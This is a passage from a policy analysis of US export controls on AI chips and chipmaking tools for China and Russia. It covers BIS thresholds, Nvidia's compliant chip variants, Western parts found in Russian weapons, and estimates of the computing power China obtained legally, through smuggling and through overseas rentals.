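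Many of these uses do not require a large AI model. Nuclear and missile simulations usually run on supercomputers at 64-bit precision, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. BIS covered simulation separately, by controlling goods for any Chinese "supercomputer". It defined a supercomputer as a machine with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Tianhe-2A, with a peak of just over 100 petaflops, would have narrowly qualified.

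Later rules gave reasons more specific to AI. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the most advanced models might be used for unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyber attacks and the guidance of hypersonic weapons. In December 2024 the Bureau added that such models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so this concern must be mainly about people outside its government who might use Chinese AI.

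### From denying the army to slowing the country

These documents reflect two aims. The narrow one is to deny chips to the PLA and the organisations that work for it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement of the 2022 rule, Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". The broad aim is to slow China's AI as a whole, which Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead implies. BIS combined the two in one sentence of the rule, which said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain the chips or to develop AI and supercomputing for uses contrary to American interests. Although the wording about uses sounds narrow, the licence requirement applied to every buyer in China.

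Officials had a practical argument for restricting civilian buyers as well as military ones. Some older controls on American citizens who help foreign weapons programmes applied only if the person knew what the help was for. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that military-civil fusion made this hard to know and so weakened the controls. A seller might believe that a university wanted chips for medical research, and the university might then use them to build a targeting system for the navy. If neither the seller nor the government can tell military buyers from civilian ones, the government must either accept that some chips will reach the military or restrict everyone. CSET's purchase records support this argument because they show the PLA buying through apparently civilian intermediaries.

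In 2023 BIS also argued that the largest models are dual-use, meaning that the same model could serve a company's customers and help design a weapon. By this reasoning, a civilian firm that trains such a model adds to what the military can draw on even if the military never uses the firm's chips, so perfect tracking of buyers would not solve the problem. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves room for this argument because it allows controls on goods that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, which is a wider category than goods for its army.

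The 2023 argument is more speculative than the 2022 one. It assumes that the best civilian models would be useful for military tasks and that the PLA would be able to adopt them, but many authors in Bresnick's sample doubted that existing AI was reliable enough for combat. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement to commenters, in the same document, that it had tried to restrict trade without impairing civil applications. If large civilian models are the danger, the restrictions are partly meant to impair the civilian companies that train them.

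A military can meet its needs with a small share of a country's chips, so a country-wide restriction is better suited to slowing AI companies than to depriving the PLA of chips. Officials nevertheless usually justified the restriction by citing the PLA.

Another commenter objected that most Chinese military systems use older, simpler chips made in China, and predicted that China could eventually produce better ones, more slowly and at significant cost. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. This reply covers a fairly small part of an army's equipment. It also mixes the chips inside a missile, which have to be small and robust, with the chips in the laboratory that designed it, which are the ones the rule mainly restricted.

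Another comment was that the controls had already significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS acknowledged that it might be creating an opening for them, and said it had tried to choose "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and could not yet make.

### A limit that was easy to pass under

The 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Traffic between a chip and its own memory did not count. The data-transfer condition was presumably meant to single out chips built for large clusters, since graphics cards for video games can do a lot of arithmetic but lack fast connections to one another.

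The A100 met both conditions. It has 12 links of 50 gigabytes a second each, exactly 600 in total. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with only eight links active and no other change of importance to AI. In March 2023 it did the same with the H100, reducing the 18 links to eight in the H800, and neither change required a new design or production line.

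The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for the versions with NVLink connections. For the A100 and A800, they are for the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory. TPP is calculated from the dense 16-bit speed.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule | Licence for China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
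| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | No (launched later) | No |

The H800 had more than three times the TPP of the restricted A100. A buyer gave up only some speed in moving data between chips. That speed matters in training because a large model is spread over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results at every step. If each chip must send 10 gigabytes to its neighbours, this takes 33 milliseconds at the A100's 300 gigabytes a second in each direction, and 50 milliseconds at the H800's 200. But a chip can often calculate while it is sending, and engineers can divide the model so that less data has to move. The extra 17 milliseconds may then add little or nothing to training time.

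The Bureau of Industry and Security reached much the same conclusion, writing in 2023 that it had learned of chips not covered by the 2022 limits that were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. For about a year, then, the rule hardly reduced the computing power a Chinese company could buy from Nvidia. But it made Nvidia's customers less certain of future supply, and it restricted chipmaking equipment from the start. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial if the factories made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with three-dimensional transistors, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

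### The limits of October 2023

BIS announced the replacement on 17 October 2023. The new limits do not contain the link-speed condition, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also reports that BIS removed it, although BIS said in one reply to commenters that it would stay. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence regardless of link speed, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

Dropping the condition on connection speed meant that the control would also cover some gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and was not covered in 2022 because its connections were slow. BIS therefore set looser rules for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were not controlled, and exporters of those above that level needed only to give BIS advance notice.

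Regulators also had to prevent manufacturers from selling the same power in smaller pieces. If the only limit were 4,800, a company could cut an A100 design in half, sell two chips with a TPP of 2,496 each and let the customer join them. The solution was a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The area counts only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of modern processes. An A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is

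4,992 / 826 = 6.04

and half an A100 has the same density, because TPP and area both fall by half. BIS required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, just below that of the A100. Both halves would need one.

Below this level, BIS set up a category of less powerful data-centre chips that exporters could send to China after giving notice. It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A data-centre chip could avoid the controls altogether only if it had low total performance or spread its performance over a large area of silicon. The second option is expensive because a large chip costs nearly as much to make even if little of it works.

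Nvidia took that option with the H20. It used the same piece of silicon as the H100, 814 square millimetres in area, and disabled most of the arithmetic. The result was a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of

2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The H20 was therefore about 1 percent below the first limit for notified chips, and its density was too low to meet the alternative limit, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or a notice. Unlike the A800, it was a large step down for anyone training a model, with less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance.

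The H20 lost much less performance in inference than in training. To produce each word or fragment of a word, a chip running a language model normally has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 60 gigabytes. The H100 can read this about 56 times a second, and the H20 about 67 times because its memory is faster. The H20 can therefore answer a single user more quickly. The H100 is faster when it handles many users together, because it then reads the parameters once for all of them and the speed is limited by arithmetic, where it is stronger. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and BIS had written its thresholds with training in mind. An armed force that wanted to run trained models could still buy a suitable American chip, at least through a civilian intermediary.

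BIS also extended the rule to more countries, partly because of credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It did not yet restrict rented computing power, but it asked cloud companies for advice on the subject, including whether they should have to verify their customers.

### The memory controls of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. BIS justified the control by saying that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and speed, and that these models could support military, intelligence and cyber operations as well as mass surveillance. It required a licence for stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The H100's five stacks together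 deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. Each stack therefore delivers 670 gigabytes a second from an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS said that every type of HBM then in production was above the limit.

The rule covered only HBM sold separately. HBM already mounted beside a processor fell under the limits for AI chips, so the rule did not stop sales of the H20, which had a large supply of it. The rule was aimed at Chinese AI chips. Huawei and other Chinese designers could have their processors made in China, but they depended on SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States for HBM. BIS could restrict the South Korean companies' sales through the foreign direct product rule because their factories used American technology.

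Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List in the same package, along with new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. In explaining the rules, BIS emphasised China's wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which it connected to the goal of a world-class military by 2049. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. By then the broad aim was explicit, whereas readers had previously had to infer it from the scope of the licence requirement.

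### What the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan said

The United States needed foreign help to make its controls on chipmaking work. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the best machines for lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and Japanese firms lead in several other steps. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. The Netherlands and Japan then restricted chipmaking equipment but not AI chips.

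In a letter to parliament in March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said new export controls were meant to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction. They were also meant to prevent unwanted long-term dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. She did not name China or ASML. From September 2023, exporters of certain advanced lithography machines needed a Dutch licence. A year later the government extended the requirement to two older models, citing increased security risks given the geopolitical situation.

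Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, and they took effect that July. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, said that Japan wanted to stop the military use of advanced technology and was meeting its responsibility to international peace as a technological nation. He denied that the controls targeted any one country. Exporters could use simpler procedures for 42 friendly destinations but needed individual licences for other destinations, including China.

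These explanations are closer to the narrow American aim than to Sullivan's. Neither minister spoke of keeping China's AI as far behind as possible. The Dutch reference to technological leadership comes closest, but it was about the position of Dutch industry. China was a major customer and could retaliate, so both governments had reasons to be discreet and may not have stated publicly everything that persuaded them. Even so, both accepted restrictions on equipment without publicly endorsing the larger American goal.

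Taiwan's position was different because the PLA threatens the island itself. In October 2022 its economy ministry treated the American rule mainly as a compliance matter, saying that Taiwanese chip companies followed the law and served customers around the world. Taiwan's own measures focused more on keeping secrets from leaving the island. In December 2023 the government published a list of 22 core technologies, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres and below, on the legal ground that leaks to foreign or hostile forces would seriously harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. Taiwan also keeps a list of organisations to which its firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. It did not add Huawei or SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, until June 2025, when it cited arms proliferation and other national security concerns.

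## Russia since 2022: restricted chips in weapons on the battlefield

Russia has fired many thousands of missiles and drones at Ukraine since February 2022, and Ukrainian specialists collect the wreckage, which can be examined to see which chips the weapons contain. Nobody outside China can take apart the PLA's newest missiles in this way. The Russian wreckage allows a partial check of Sullivan's claim that export controls could degrade Russia's battlefield capabilities.

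### The controls of February 2022

The United States issued its main rule on the day of the invasion, and it was far broader than the chip rule for China that followed in October. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Imposes Second Round of Sanctions on Russia and Belarus* quotes its aim of restricting what Russia needs to "project power and fulfill its strategic ambitions". According to Wilson Sonsini's *Biden Administration Implements Significant BIS Controls*, the rule covered every item in seven categories of the Commerce Control List, from electronics and computers to aircraft engines. The US government expected the controls to cut off half of Russia's technology imports in the long term.

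The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) set a general policy of refusing licences and created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for all of Russia and one for Russian military users. The bureau also put 49 military users on the Entity List. The law-firm note *Final Rule Adds Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* explains that military buyers needed a licence for everything under US export rules, however simple. The European Union, Japan, Britain and others introduced similar controls.

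### What investigators found in the weapons

The first large study was *Silicon Lifeline*, published in August 2022 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Researchers examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, radios and jamming equipment. They found at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of which appeared to come from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022) reported that two American firms, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, had made nearly a quarter of the Western parts.

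Russia must have built most of these weapons before the new rules, so the study shows how much it depended on foreign chips at the start. The study also casts doubt on Sullivan's story about chips from dishwashers. Many of the components were of a kind found in microwaves and other household goods, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). If Russian weapons already contained such chips, finding more of them later is poor evidence that the controls had made Russia desperate.

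Ukraine has continued the work on a larger scale. Its anti-corruption agency, NACP (2023), opened a public database with more than 2,000 foreign components at launch. By April 2025 it held 4,672 from 164 weapons, according to dev.ua. War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, the database's own page, listed 6,377 from 214 weapons in November 2026. The 50 weapons added between those dates averaged about 34 components each, compared with 28 for the earlier ones. Newly examined weapons therefore don't seem to contain fewer foreign parts, although the mix of weapons changes and investigators may have become more thorough.

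*Американські чипи летять на Україну* (2026), from the Ukrainian magazine Фокус, uses the database to tally the headquarters locations of the companies whose parts are in the Kh-101 cruise missile, the Iskander-M ballistic missile and the jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone.

| Weapon | Parts listed | US makers | Chinese makers | Swiss makers | Russian makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 | 138 | 83.3% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
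| Iskander-M | 177 | 52.5% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 21.5% |
| Geran-4 | 74 | 47.3% | 16.2% | 13.5% | None identified |

These percentages are shares of entries in a list, so a cheap voltage regulator counts as much as the main processor. The database also describes engines and warheads separately, and Фокус warns that the low Russian share doesn't mean the Kh-101 is almost entirely foreign. An American brand on a part also doesn't prove that an American company sold it to Russia.

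Dates stamped on the parts are more informative about the controls. In a Geran-4 shot down near Kyiv in August 2026, investigators found a microcontroller from the Swiss company STMicroelectronics dated February 2026. The Insider's *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие* describes this and other recent finds, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its partners. If the date is genuine, the chip took at most six months to get from the factory into a drone over Ukraine. But some markings may be false. The German manufacturer Infineon said that a transistor in the same drone with its name on it was probably counterfeit.

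### Prices, delays and substitutes

Recovered weapons are a biased sample because they can't include the missiles that Russia failed to build for lack of a chip. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 percent of the foreign components arrive through China, and each middleman presumably takes a margin. Russia probably pays more than an ordinary customer would, but researchers can't tell from the recovered parts how much more.

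There is clearer evidence that Russia has replaced American chips with Chinese ones. Russia's Kometa navigation modules protect missiles, drones and guided bombs from jamming by using several small antennas to separate the satellite signal from the interference. The classic version relies on a programmable chip from the American company Altera. But when Ukrainian military intelligence took apart an antenna of this general type in 2025, only two of its 15 components were American. Most of the others were Chinese, and the main processor came from the Beijing Microelectronics Technology Institute, dev.ua reported. Switching foreign suppliers is much easier than building a domestic chip industry.

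Shortages have not prevented mass production of these modules. UA.News' *The Main Intelligence Directorate (GUR) has uncovered foreign components* gives a Ukrainian estimate that Russian arms companies ordered well over 100,000 of them in 2026. Nobody can tell from the wreckage whether Russia would have made more, or made them more cheaply, without the controls.

Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, claims larger effects. He said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s sanctions chief says foreign parts found in all Russian weapons* that Russia had not produced "a single fully functional aircraft in three years", and that a Chinese manufacturer had told Russian customers it could not deliver certain goods because of sanctions. He presumably meant airliners, since Russia's air force continued to receive new combat jets. The controls should cause refused deliveries, but one example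 doesn't show how often they happen, and Vlasiuk's job is to argue for more sanctions.

The controls have probably made Russian weapons more expensive and some of them harder to build, but they have not come close to stopping production. RUSI hoped in 2022 that the right policies could make the decline of Russia's military permanent, which has not happened.

### Nvidia modules in drones and missiles

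Most of the chips in these weapons have nothing to do with AI. The main exception is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and cameras. One module is smaller than a bank card. The cheapest version costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. A German shop sells a more powerful version, the Orin NX, for €685.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Jetson Orin module in the V2U, a small Russian attack drone used mainly in the Sumy region. The module sat inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203, and most of the drone's other parts were also Chinese. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports that the drone had only one satellite-navigation unit, which the Ukrainians took as a sign that jamming had made satellite navigation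 unreliable. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* explains that the V2U navigates by comparing pictures from its camera with stored photographs of the terrain. A pilot can also take over through a Ukrainian mobile network.

That month a similar module and a camera turned up in a Shahed-136, a larger long-range drone. UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* reports that analysts thought the drone was an Iranian original rather than a Russian-built copy, so the module may have been installed in Iran.

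In August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reported a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile. Its report, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. No independent examiner has confirmed the find, according to Volný's *Ukrajinská rozvědka*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* uses the markings to date the module's manufacture to March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October 2025. Either date is about three years or more after the controls began.

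The best-documented case is a series of attacks on the city of Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, in which Russia tested AI on its cheap Molniya drones. On 6 July a drone killed three people near a petrol station. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian officers and drone experts believed human operators had chosen the petrol station and the drone had then chosen what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. In earlier systems, a person chose the target and AI only steered the drone over the last stretch.

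The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained Jetson Orin modules, and Nvidia confirmed that a photographed device was its product. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone would not prove much, because a drone can also fly a fixed route without a pilot. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted module, on which Ukrainian specialists found pictures of the terrain and code that, they say, showed the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

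The hardware is well established, but the account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian experts, who have not published the code. The modules came from other drones, so the evidence about the fatal drone is even less direct. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

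It is also unclear how much the AI helps. The drone of 6 July failed to get around a building next to the petrol station and exploded against it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that a drone can easily learn to recognise a howitzer or an armoured vehicle, but would struggle to tell a soldier's civilian car from anyone else's. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that had just entered serial production, homes in on a target after an operator has selected it. Even this limited AI is useful, because it lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot.

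### Why a module is harder to deny than a cluster

The Orin NX is far too weak for the AI-chip rules to restrict. Nvidia advertises up to 157 trillion "sparse" operations a second at 8 bits. The ordinary figure is about half, which gives a TPP of

78.5 × 8 = 628

or about an eighth of the 4,800 limit. Tom's Hardware therefore describes such modules as free of export controls. For most buyers that is broadly right. A sale to a Russian weapons maker, however, almost certainly needs a licence under the 2022 rules for Russia, which apply to simple goods as well. The law already forbids what is happening, and the difficulty is in enforcing it.

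Nvidia says that it doesn't sell the modules in Russia, that many resellers offer used ones, and that it cannot track modules after a sale. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 3 million developers who have built on its robotics products, so an order for 50 modules, enough for 50 drones, looks like any other. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia* cites an estimate by US investigators that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through grey-market routes in 2023. That sum would buy 34,000 modules at $500 each, enough for a serious drone programme, but fewer than 600 H100s at $30,000 each.

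Stricter enforcement could still have some effect by raising the price. A few hundred dollars more hardly matters in a cruise missile, but in a drone as cheap as the Molniya, the module may be one of the most expensive parts, and a higher price could limit how many drones carry one.

A large training cluster is much easier to control. At about $30,000 each, ten thousand H100s would cost about $300 million, and the chips alone would use seven megawatts. The buyer also needs fast connections between them and a steady supply of spare parts. A smuggler would have to move thousands of chips to one place without any seller or intelligence service noticing. Loose Orin NX modules are a poor substitute because they have slower memory and no fast links to one another. About 25 of them match an H100 in arithmetic, but each reads its memory at only about 100 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for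 the H100.

But the AI in these drones doesn't need a large cluster even for training. Suppose, as a rough example, that engineers have 100,000 pictures of possible targets and a small recognition model that takes 30 billion operations to analyse one picture. Learning from a picture takes about three times as much work as analysing it, and the model might go through the whole collection 300 times:

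100,000 × 300 × 3 × 30 billion = 2.7 × 10^18 operations

This is less than a three-millionth of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. One A100 could do it in two and a half hours at its theoretical peak, or in about a day at a tenth of that speed, and a good gaming graphics card would take about as long. In the terms of the 1995 test, the slowest computer that can do the job is far slower than the fastest one anybody can buy without restriction. Restrictions on big clusters could not have prevented this kind of AI in Russia, or Chinese military systems that need little computing power.

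The Russian case is therefore strong evidence that a formal ban doesn't keep small, cheap chips out of weapons, even when it covers nearly all electronics and many governments take part. It provides little evidence about whether restricting clusters slows the development of large AI models, or whether having worse models weakens an army. A recovered module contains a finished model but usually no trace of the computer that trained it. Russia also had no AI companies on the scale of China's for the controls to hold back. And if its armed forces use large models to analyse intelligence or plan operations, those models run in data centres, so they wouldn't turn up in the wreckage Ukraine collects.

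## How much computing power China was denied, 2022 to 2026

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in China, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, indictments and press reports. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk newsletter, April 2026) covers the most sources. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 and an H20 as 0.15.

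| Source of compute, to about the end of 2025 | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A100s and similar AMD chips bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 for all legal imports |
| A800s and H800s | 155,000 | |
| H20s and similar AMD chips | 245,000 | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
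| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

American companies designed the chips behind roughly two-thirds of the total.

### What Nvidia could still sell

Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 A100s before the first rule. This is the least certain of the figures for legal purchases, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and Zakaria had to estimate China's share. Even a large error would barely change the total, since these chips now make up about 2 percent of it.

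In the year after the rule, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Together these chips had two and a half times the compute of all the A100s they had bought in the two years before the rule. They might have bought more without the rule, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere in 2023. But the rule can't have denied them much if sales grew this fast under it.

The October 2023 limits had more effect. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the San Francisco research group Epoch AI, values these sales at almost $18 billion. Together, the chips had only about as much computing power as 224,000 H100s.

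But the H20's strength was its fast memory, which matters most for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second, the same chips equal

1.5 million × 4.0 / 3.35 = 1.8 million H100s

or eight times the arithmetic figure. Until April 2025, then, the controls denied China much more training capacity than inference capacity.

The export controls also kept the best chips off the legal market in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times. The policy change that made H200 licences possible then cut the gap to 3.54 times.

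### Smuggled chips

Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their 90 percent range is about 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, and both numbers are guesses based on what reporters saw. The range is so wide because each seller could handle anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

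Epoch AI used a version of this method and checked it by adding up the chips that had allegedly left legal channels. Public allegations for 2024 and 2025 come to about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that most of the rest did too. Another two-fifths comes from press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seemed to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. About nine-tenths of the alleged total therefore depends on two cases that no court had decided when Epoch wrote. The firmest case, a plea deal over a firm called Hao Global, involves only 1,776 H100-class chips believed to have reached China.

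Most smuggling presumably never comes to light, so Epoch scaled up the allegations. It assumed that reporters and prosecutors detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. This approach gives a median of 530,000 H100e, and the count of sellers gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

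ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, but the disagreement is minor. The main difference is that Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to two or three H100s. Both estimates are also sensitive to new evidence. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on Epoch's range that doesn't depend on news reports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two countries may classify some goods differently. But if the gap of about $3 billion was AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, China obtained about 170,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. That would suggest the lower end of Epoch's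 range is, if anything, too low.

A smuggled chip may be worth less to its owner than a legal one, because Nvidia won't service it. Zakaria considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can keep a large cluster of smuggled chips running.

### Chips rented abroad

Chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries don't appear in any count of exports to China. Zakaria estimated these at about a million H100e, using known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and a multiplier for projects that nobody has found. The true figure could be very different. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that American cloud companies own, subtracts what American laboratories rent, and arrives at a lower bound of 670,000 and an upper bound of 9 million.

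The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reached a figure close to Zakaria's. It estimated that rented compute makes up about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100e available to China in 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post. IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. SANA, the Syrian news agency, relaying Australia's ABC, puts the rented share at about 23 percent and says three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

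In late November 2026, after the United States had restricted the largest rentals, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the newsletter's estimate of the rented share of China's compute from more than a third to about a fifth. But it also estimated that rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100e of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, or a third of that compute. If nearly all the rented chips are good enough for such training, these figures imply that China has access to about 6 million H100e in total, well above IFP's estimate of 4.6 million.

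ChinaTalk later concluded that rented chips in foreign data centres can be used for large training runs. This is more convincing than Zakaria's view in April that the delay in sending data to and from China would probably rule such runs out. During training, the chips exchange data almost entirely with one another inside the building, so it makes little difference if instructions from Beijing arrive a fraction of a second late. Rented chips also tend to be newer and to sit in larger clusters than those inside China.

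Chinese companies vary in how much they depend on overseas data centres. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, December 2026) reported that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge named Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, and Alibaba as relying on them more heavily.

### What holds back Chinese chips

Chinese chips are the largest source of computing power in China. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. The rest comes from companies such as Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu.

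The first obstacle is lithography, in which shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, and ASML may not sell them to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines with 193-nanometre light. To print finer lines than these machines can print in one exposure, SMIC exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the last, so the factory produces fewer wafers and more defective chips.

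SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. In a separate study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about half of TSMC's density until 2030. The rules of 2022 to 2024 did not cause all of this gap, because Washington and its allies began restricting chipmaking tools during the first Trump administration.

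Huawei could make up for lower density with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A the area of the chip. Suppose, as an illustration, that D is 0.2. Each of the two pieces of silicon (called dies) in the Ascend 910C covers about 6.65 square centimetres, and only 26 percent of such dies would work. The dies in its successor, the Ascend 950, cover about 4 square centimetres, and 45 percent would work. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. As a result the 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, less than the 910C it follows.

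Much of what counts as Chinese output until 2025 wasn't made in China, so the figure of 904,000 is partly a measure of how badly the controls leaked. TSMC illicitly produced nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that argues for keeping the controls. A 910C takes two dies and a 910B takes one, so the 1.25 million Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies, all of which TSMC could have supplied. SMIC certainly made some of them, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

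### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the controls of December 2024 took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks during 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Analysts expect that to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

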